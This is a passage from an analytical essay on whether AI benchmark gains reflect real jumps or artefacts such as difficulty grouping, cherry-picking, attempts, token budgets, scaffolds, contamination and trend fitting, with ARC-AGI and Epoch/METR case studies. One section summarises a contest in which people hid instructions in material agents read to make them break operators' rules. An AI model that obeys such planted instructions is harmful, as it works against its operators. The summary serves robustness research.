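|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Wu and Lo attribute the early decline on hard questions to tempting wrong answers. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but often misses the negation does worse than one that guesses. They suggest that the dip on easy questions reflects a known pattern in which networks overfit as they grow, then improve again.

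They found similar opposing trends on five BIG-bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. On MMLU and arithmetic, performance still rose steeply under their continuous score, so the usual rescoring test would not have explained the rise. Separating the questions by difficulty revealed changes in performance that the average had hidden.

The grouping method probably exaggerates the pattern. Wu and Lo defined the hard questions as those on which the models below the threshold did worst, then plotted the same models' results. Some questions will be in the hard group because those models did badly on them by chance, and larger models would do better on these even without any special trend. The easiest group includes a question about public support for Social Security in 1935, which suggests that questions were classed as "easy" partly because small models picked the right option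 for poor reasons.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast the rise. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, their method predicted the steep rise, while a standard S-shaped curve did not. But they chose the threshold by looking at where accuracy began to rise sharply, which a forecaster would not know in advance. They also acknowledge that opposing trends may not explain every emergent ability, and that they studied only multiple-choice tasks.

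### Choosing which results to report

A developer that reports only the benchmarks with the largest gains can make ordinary progress look like a jump. Suppose a new model gains an average of 5 points across 20 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The largest gain will typically be about 12 points, even if nothing unusual happened on that benchmark.

Kaliaperumal compared OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna with the older, more expensive GPT-5.5 on the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. Luna scored higher on 9 and lower on 14. It scored higher on 7 of the 10 that covered agents and professional work, so someone who saw only those would think Luna was clearly the better model. On one test of long-context recall, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

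A missing score doesn't prove that a developer cherry-picked its results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Both tests are saturated, which is a good reason to drop them, but developers may also omit a result because of cost or strategy.

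### Attempts and token budgets

Allowing a model more attempts can greatly raise its score. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a pass@16 of about 81%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to keep failing the same questions. If it always solves 10% of the questions and never solves the rest, its score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. Kaliaperumal tested a small open model on 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with one answer per problem, and 79 when a problem counted as solved if any of four sampled answers was correct. Four independent attempts at a 58% success rate would have solved about 97.

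The score was only 62 when the model's most common answer was the one graded. The any-of-four score is realistic for a user with a reliable checker, such as a computer program that verifies proofs, but a person who can't recognise the right answer would get something closer to 62.

Token limits also affect scores, because reasoning models write out much of their working before they answer. In an extreme case from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same model scored 0.08% on a mathematics benchmark with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. The shorter limit cut off almost every response before the answer.

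The best measurements for frontier models come from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026, keeping the agent software the same and raising the token budgets well beyond those in most published tests.

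| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

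The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The usual limits on the two software benchmarks were already generous, so the small gains there do not mean that budgets are unimportant. AISI found that increasing a lower budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, and counted a task as solved if any submission was right. This added 6 to 17 points over counting only the first submission, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it was not. Such feedback means the test measures how well the model can search for an answer with a marker's help, which may or may not resemble its intended use.

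In AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models kept improving as the budget rose, while older ones gained less. Suppose an older model scores 20% on a small budget and 25% on a large one, while its successor scores 30% and 60%. The gap is 10 points on the small budget and 35 points on the large one. If the older model was tested only on the small budget and the newer one only on the large budget, the gap appears to be 40 points.

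### Agent software, tools and time limits

On tasks with many steps, the score measures a model together with its agent software, often called a scaffold or harness. This software supplies instructions and tools, such as a command line or a way to run code. A model with a code tool, for example, can get a long multiplication right even if it can't do it unaided. The improvement is real for the user, but it isn't evidence that the network itself has learned to multiply.

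Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The programming interface used to reach the model can also affect results. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. Conditions can also change partway through a series of results, as when the scaffold received a significant upgrade in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

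Time limits explain part of the difference in scores between scaffolds. Buchanan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench with OpenAI's Codex and with a simpler scaffold called Terminus-2. Codex led by about 20 points under the standard time limits, but the gap closed when the limits were 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was slower and often ran out of time on tasks, though it could solve most of the ones Codex solved. Across all the scaffolds they tested, more than half of the failed runs were timeouts.

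A faster model could therefore show a sharp jump in performance without generalising to any new kind of task, though its speed would still be useful in practice.

### Running the checks

The easiest check is to compare the two models' success rates at each level of question difficulty, using other models to estimate difficulty. If general ability has risen smoothly, most of the gain in points should come from questions that were slightly too hard for the old model. For example, with a = 1 and a gain of two units, success might rise from 95% to 99% on easy questions, from 27% to 73% on medium ones and from 0.7% to 5% on very hard ones. If success on the very hard questions rose to 60% instead, a single smooth gain in ability would not explain it. A new method might explain it, but so might repaired tasks, leaked answers or a new tool.

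The next step is to convert the scores to log-odds, preferably within each difficulty group, and compare the latest gain with earlier ones. Scores of 5%, 18% and 50% from three models released at equal intervals correspond to log-odds of about −2.9, −1.5 and 0. The second gain is much larger in percentage points, but the two are about equal in log-odds. If the third model had scored 95%, the second gain would have been about three times the first in log-odds, which would need another explanation.

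This check can give a different answer from the earlier one for compounding errors. In the earlier example, where the scores were 1%, 8% and 60%, steady progress in log-odds would put the third model at about 43%, compared with 25% under the compounding formula. That leaves 17 points unexplained instead of 35. Log-odds suit separate questions, while the compounding formula suits tasks in which every step has to succeed. If it isn't clear which applies, it is best to give both figures.

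If a jump remains, the evaluator should rerun both models with the same tools, number of attempts, time limit and token budget. If the gap between them disappears, the original test conditions produced it. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide range of matched budgets. A gap at every budget probably comes from the models, while a gap only at large budgets suggests that the newer model gains more from working for longer.

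Using the same software for every model can still favour some of them, as the Terminus-2 results show. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model on Terminus-2 to keep the comparison fair, but a tight time limit could still penalise models that are slow with that software. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold adequate for comparing models, and developers' own products necessary for measuring the most a model can do. An evaluator who can afford it should test both models on a standard scaffold and on their developers' own products.

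Each run also needs repeating. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. That variation is small compared with a 40-point jump but large enough to account for many reported improvements.

Finally, the comparison should use benchmarks chosen before the new model appeared and include every result, so that nobody can select the largest gains afterwards. The benchmarks should include tests on which the older model scored well above the floor and the newer one is likely to score well below the ceiling, because those tests can measure the size of the change.

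## Testing whether the gain carries over to new and altered tasks

A model can improve on a well-made benchmark, under fair test conditions, without improving at anything else. Testing generalisation requires questions the model can't have seen, or familiar questions altered enough that a remembered answer doesn't help.

### Leaks, practice and coverage

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into the training data. If a model has memorised a share f of a benchmark and can solve a share q of the rest, it scores f + (1 − f)q. A model that can solve 40% of the questions scores 58% once it has memorised 30% of them. A newer model could therefore gain 18 points just by training on a more recent copy of the web.

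Developers can search their training data for the test questions, but a text search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they usually compare the model's score on the original test with its score on new questions of the same difficulty. The model in the example would score only 40% on the new questions.

Training aimed at the benchmark's type of task is harder to detect, because no question leaks. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, describe programs that generate almost unlimited puzzles of a given type, and note that developers increasingly use such puzzles in the later stages of training. When they trained a model on puzzles continually generated at the edge of its ability, it scored 71.8 on one type of puzzle, against 33.3 with an ordinary training method. The test used difficulty settings that were not used in training, so the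 model had generalised to new puzzles, but only within one type.

A model can also score higher because its training data include more cases like those in the test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that reasoning models work reliably where their training data cover the subject and the task gives a clear signal of success. On this view, broader training data may raise a newer model's score without improving its ability to handle unfamiliar material. The broader coverage is still useful to anyone who needs the added material.

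### Effective robustness

Researchers in image recognition developed a way to separate a general improvement from a change in how well models generalise. They tested many models on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, and on altered versions of it, such as new photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that accuracy on the ordinary test predicted accuracy on the altered ones well. When both accuracies are converted to log-odds and plotted against each other, most models lie near a straight line.

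Effective robustness is the accuracy on altered data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

effective robustness = A(altered) − β(A(ordinary)),

where A is accuracy and β is the prediction from the line. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the procedure: fit the line to a set of reference models, use it to predict the new model's accuracy on the altered data, and compare that with the result. In the made-up example below, the log-odds on altered data are always 0.8 lower than on ordinary data for the older models.

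| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Altered accuracy predicted by the line | Altered accuracy observed | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Older model 2 | 75% | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| New model, case A | 90% | 80% | 81% | +1 point |
| New model, case B | 90% | 80% | 88% | +8 points |

In case A, the new model has progressed along the existing line. The gap between its two scores is 9 points, compared with 20 for the first older model, but the line predicts nearly all of that narrowing. A shrinking gap is therefore not enough to show better generalisation. Case B departs from the line, which is evidence that the relation between performance on ordinary and altered tasks has changed.

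A model above the line can still do worse on altered data than a model on it. Suppose a training method cuts a model's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 75%, and its altered accuracy is then 62%. Its effective robustness is +5 points, but 62% is well below the 80% altered accuracy that the line predicts for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in altered accuracy that a training method produces.

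The best-known models to depart from the line are CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained on images and their captions from the web. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), two CLIP models with about 60% accuracy on ImageNet were well above the line on all seven altered datasets. The paper attributes this to pretraining on extra data. Taori and colleagues had already found that the main outliers among accurate models had been trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. A departure from the line can therefore be a real change in generalisation that comes from broader coverage in the training data, without a critical point.

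The choice of test questions can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older network, ResNet-50, had misclassified, so models about as accurate as ResNet-50 do unusually badly on it. Researchers fit its line in two pieces, one for models less accurate than ResNet-50 and one for models more accurate. Language-model benchmarks made from questions that current models fail may have a similar bend, and the next model's score on them may rise steeply for that reason alone.

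### Altered and newly written problems

Researchers have run simpler versions of this comparison on language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than a thousand new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some model families were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K text tended to show larger drops. The accuracy of the frontier models of the time fell little, so test problems leaking into training data could not explain most of their lead.

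In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied noticeably between versions and were mostly lower than on the originals. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer lowered scores far more. The worst-affected model lost about 65 points, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, lost 17.5.

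That difference suggests that the newer type of model resists distraction better. But o1-preview also started from a higher score, and without a fitted line, these results don't show how much of the difference is due to that.

Contests held after a model's training ended give clearer evidence of whether leaked questions explain its scores. *LiveCodeBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Jain and colleagues, records the publication date of each programming problem. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023, around when the models were released, which suggests that they had seen some of the earlier problems. Mathematics olympiads set new problems each year, so leaked questions probably don't explain the gains there, but practice on similar problems probably does.

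### Puzzles of rising size

Another way to alter a task is to keep its rules and increase its size. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models usually solved the puzzle with few disks but almost never with about ten or more. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

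This "collapse" looks like a phase transition in reverse, with puzzle size as the control parameter, but compounding errors can produce the same curve. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles (31 moves), 8% of eight-disk puzzles (255 moves) and almost no ten-disk puzzles (1,023 moves).

In the reply *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen pointed out two faults in the test. The larger puzzles needed more output than the models could write. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens per move. In the River Crossing puzzle, the versions with six or more pairs of travellers and a three-seat boat had no solution, so the models failed whatever they did. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the Hanoi moves, models could write one for 15 disks.

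The output limit can't explain the failures at eight to ten disks, though, because a thousand moves fit easily within it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 replication by Varela and colleagues, let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen was therefore right about River Crossing but only partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

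Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. They suggested that the model's training data contained few River Crossing examples of that size. Limited training coverage can explain why the shorter puzzle was harder, but compounding errors can't.

Later models can carry out much longer procedures. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could do more than 2,000 additions in one turn, twice as many steps as a ten-disk puzzle needs. Addition is simpler than solving the puzzle, so this result isn't a direct retest, but it makes a fixed limit on procedure length very unlikely.

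### ARC-AGI and the rise of o3

ARC-AGI gives the longest record of performance on deliberately unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it requires only basic ideas such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

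Language models' scores on ARC-AGI rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, at about $4,560 per puzzle. Both costs are based on prices ARC Prize updated later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the improvement a "step-function increase" and put the cost of paying a person at roughly $5 per puzzle.

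The rise is less abrupt than it looks, for several reasons. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The lower-compute setting took six samples per puzzle, and the higher-compute one took 1,024. Brute-force search programs had scored up to 50% years earlier.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a different o3, which used less computation and was not trained directly on ARC-AGI. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Other models that reasoned in a single chain of thought had levelled off at about 30%. In log-odds, the gain from GPT-4o's 5% to 30% is 2.1 and the gain from 30% to 53% is about 1.0, so the larger change came before o3, with reasoning models as a group.

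That change is still one of the strongest candidates for a real shift in generalisation. Years of larger models had barely raised the score, and then a different way of using the model raised it. Chollet suggested that o3 searches through possible solutions written in ordinary language, whereas earlier models retrieved a stored method and applied it, though he acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. If he was right, the gain came from a new method that the developer introduced, which need not involve a critical point in the network.

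### A harder version of the same puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complex. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The released version of o3 scored at most 2.9%, so most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1 did not carry over.

Scores then rose quickly. Chollet and colleagues report that the winner of the 2025 contest, which limited computing costs, scored 24%, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%. Software from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54% by having it repeatedly revise its answers, but this also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

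The 2026 scores are a good test of effective robustness. ARC Prize lists 37 entries from June to November with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of these scores accounts for about 96% of the variation in ARC-AGI-2 scores. The entries range from an NVIDIA model, with 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, to GPT-6.2, with 98.5% and 95.8%. Models from eight developers scored between 88.5% and 91.2% on ARC-AGI-1, and all of them scored between 57% and 66% on ARC-AGI-2. The strongest new models therefore follow the same line as much weaker ones.

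OpenAI's o3, from 2025, falls below that line. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, did about as well as o3 on the first version (53.5% against 53%) but better on the second (10.3% against 2.9%). The relation between scores on the two versions may therefore have changed from one generation of models to the next. However, o3's score on the second version represents only three or four puzzles out of 120, and developers of later models had a year to train on puzzles of the new type.

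Specialised systems also show how much training for the format can achieve. Chollet and colleagues describe a network of just 7 million parameters that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, above the released o3. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. The contest ran without internet access, so entrants could not use the commercial frontier models.

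### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The model receives a grid and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the median number people needed on their first attempt. The median covers only those who completed the level, from a group of about 500 testers.

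The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took the record in June with 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The table shows the later records under ARC Prize's own agent software, including those of Claude Opus 5 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

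| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | −5.3 | |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 1.1 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | −2.5 | 1.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 | 0.9 |

In percentage points, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra seem to score far above every earlier model. In log-odds, the gains are similar in size, although the two largest came within eight weeks of each other. A result missing from the series could change this. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20%, and the first of them, Claude Fable 5, came out in early June. If it belongs in the series, the gain from Opus 4.8 is 2.8 in log-odds, by far the largest.

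The agent software also has a large effect on scores. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. At the low effort setting, the same model's score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

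According to The Decoder, Chollet considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose, available to every customer and clearly reported. They are a reasonable way to measure what a model can do in practice, but a chart that compares an older model's standard score with a newer model's adapter score exaggerates the difference between the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the same complaint about the low official score of GPT-5.6 Sol.

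GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol, even with similar settings. If the settings tripled Sol's score on the non-public games too, its 7.78% would rise to about 23%. Eight weeks later, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize again called the result a "step-function change".

Older models achieved much of this performance with other software. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored about 99% on the public games. The figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's, because they used the stronger model to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better score, and because the public games may be easier. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that models before Astra lacked the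 underlying ability.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes a contest entry in which a modified open model tested hypotheses about each game and saved the confirmed rules in files. The entry scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone.

ARC Prize observed one pattern that resembles two states. Once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, and intermediate performance is rare. The structure of the games may be enough to explain this, because partly understanding a rule doesn't help a player much. Testing for two states in the network would require comparing training runs rather than levels of a game.

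ARC-AGI-2 scores predict scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games much less well than ARC-AGI-1 scores predict ARC-AGI-2 scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap suggests that some models have a skill in exploring and remembering that the earlier puzzles did not measure. Differences in agent software may also explain part of the gap, since ARC Prize's combined list doesn't include the software used for each score.

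The sceptic Gary Marcus accepts that Astra builds symbolic models of the games, and sees its robustness as the key unknown. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he expects many more problems on open-ended, real-world tasks. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The scores are strong evidence that Astra generalises to new games in that format, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

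### Misleading and hostile inputs

If a jump in accuracy reflected a general change of state, resistance to deliberate manipulation might improve too. The clearest evidence that accuracy can improve without a matching improvement in resistance is from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 study of a public contest run by Zou, Lin and colleagues. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules, either by attacking them directly in chat or by hiding instructions in material the agents read. About 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded.

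A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. In follow-up tests, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Zou and colleagues found little correlation between an agent's resistance and its size, general ability or reasoning time.

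*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe and colleagues, compared models of different sizes within the same families. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to attacks without training against them, but when given such training they learned from fewer examples than smaller models did. Attackers' success rose smoothly as they used more computation, with no threshold at which a model became safe or unsafe.

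Neither study tests successive frontier models against a fixed set of attacks, so the studies cannot rule out an abrupt improvement in some later model. A developer could cause one by adding training against attacks, and resistance would then rise suddenly with little change in accuracy. To interpret such a rise, evaluators would need to run the same attacks on the models before and after it, with the same number of attempts, and then try attacks that the developer had not trained against.

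## Telling a jump from a faster trend

A new model can pass all the checks described so far and still only continue a trend that has become steeper. Telling a jump from a steeper trend requires scores on one measure from many models released over several years, and a prediction to compare with the new model's score.

### Four ways for scores to rise

Suppose the best score on an index is 100 at the start and 120 two years later. Six months after that, a new model scores 130, but a straight line through the earlier scores predicts 125. The extra five points have at least four possible explanations, which predict different scores for later models.

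| Hypothesis | Formula | Source of the extra points | Prediction for year 3 | Prediction for year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | y = a + bt | Chance | 130 | 140 |
| Level shift | y = a + bt + J after date T | A one-off gain | 135 | 145 |
| Slope change | y = a + bt + c(t − T) after date T | The rate doubled at year 2 | 140 | 160 |
| Smooth acceleration | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate has been rising all along | 142 | 172 |

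y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants. After a level shift, new models' scores stay a fixed distance above the old trend line, while after a slope change the distance keeps growing. The predictions for a slope change and a smooth acceleration differ by only two points at year 3, so one more model would probably not show which is right. Older scores may help, because in this example the smooth curve gives a score of 106 after one year and the other three hypotheses give 110.

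### Two long-running measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale. It uses the item response model described earlier, with a whole benchmark in place of each question. The fit estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every AI model's capability together, so it can compare AI models tested on mostly different benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

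METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P = 1/(1 + exp[−α(ln h − ln t)]),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the model's time horizon, and α sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

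METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a later estimate that, for models released since 2024, the time horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and the later one is twice as steep, so this is a change in slope. According to the post, METR's choice of tasks may have produced the change.

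When the trend is this steep, even a large gain may not stand out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, METR, 2026) reports that the time horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.5 months, it would have reached about eight hours by then, which is well inside the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

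### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful test of the four hypotheses is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Another was a pair of independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a level shift and a slope change. A third was a line with at most one break, at whatever date fitted best. The other five could bend upwards at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀.

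A flexible curve can usually fit past scores better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves on their predictions. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, checked its predictions for later ones, then added one more model and repeated this. They mainly compared the curves by their typical error over the six months after the last model in the fit. They also left out single models or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would then rank first.

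The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off gain, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. However, several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is strong evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence about how it sped up. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML.

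The study suggests that training may explain the exception. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the result. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where this is easy. This training has not focused on working within tight limits on attempts and tools, as WeirdML requires. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could easily have missed a break. They also caution that "reasoning" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and models that write out their working.

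### GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro against the line

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of the analysis. It fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, and another to the 10 non-reasoning models since GPT-4 that had led their own group. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

The new trend line is at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the old one is at about 132.6. The estimated level shift is therefore 4.7 points, and the old trend would have taken about nine months to rise that much. The slope change is the increase from 6 to 14 points a year.

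Epoch AI also calculated a 90% prediction interval around each line, the range that should contain the next leading model nine times out of ten. The interval allows for error in the ECI scores and for the scatter of models around the line. The table compares four models with the reasoning line. The last two came out after the period used to fit the line, so their predicted scores are extrapolated from it.

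| Model | Release | ECI | Fitted line | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147.4–153.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2–164.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0–168.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160.5–169.0 |

GPT-5 is almost exactly on the trend line. GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.6 points above it, or about six weeks ahead. It would have had to score more than 164.8, about four months ahead of the trend, to fall outside the interval, so this test can miss a moderate jump.

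Epoch AI used these two models' scores to draw the line, so it was likely to fit them fairly well. A stricter check is to fit a line only to the seven records up to October 2025. That line rises by 12.7 points a year and predicts a score of 158.5 for the date of GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90% interval of roughly 154.5 to 162.5. The interval does not allow for error in the individual scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's actual score is inside this range, near the top.

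The best score on this index jumped sharply in late 2024 with the first reasoning models. The four records before them had each raised it by 0.3 to 1.2 points. OpenAI's o1-mini then raised it by 6.6 points, and o1 added another 6.0 three months later. No record from then until June 2026 added more than 3.2 points.

The same table allows a rough check on the cause. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points more. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the "Thinking" version scored 5.7 points more than the other. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the equivalent gain was only 1.0 point. The three gains average 4.5 points, which is close to the estimated level shift. Three pairs are few, but they suggest that the shift came from training models to reason and letting them do so,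 rather than from anything else that changed that autumn.

The date of the break is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that ECI progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Fitting a line that can bend but not jump may explain the early date. The two lines from September 2026, extended backwards, meet in about February 2024, so a single bent line would have to turn well before the jump to pass near the scores on both sides of it.

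### A second speed-up at Anthropic

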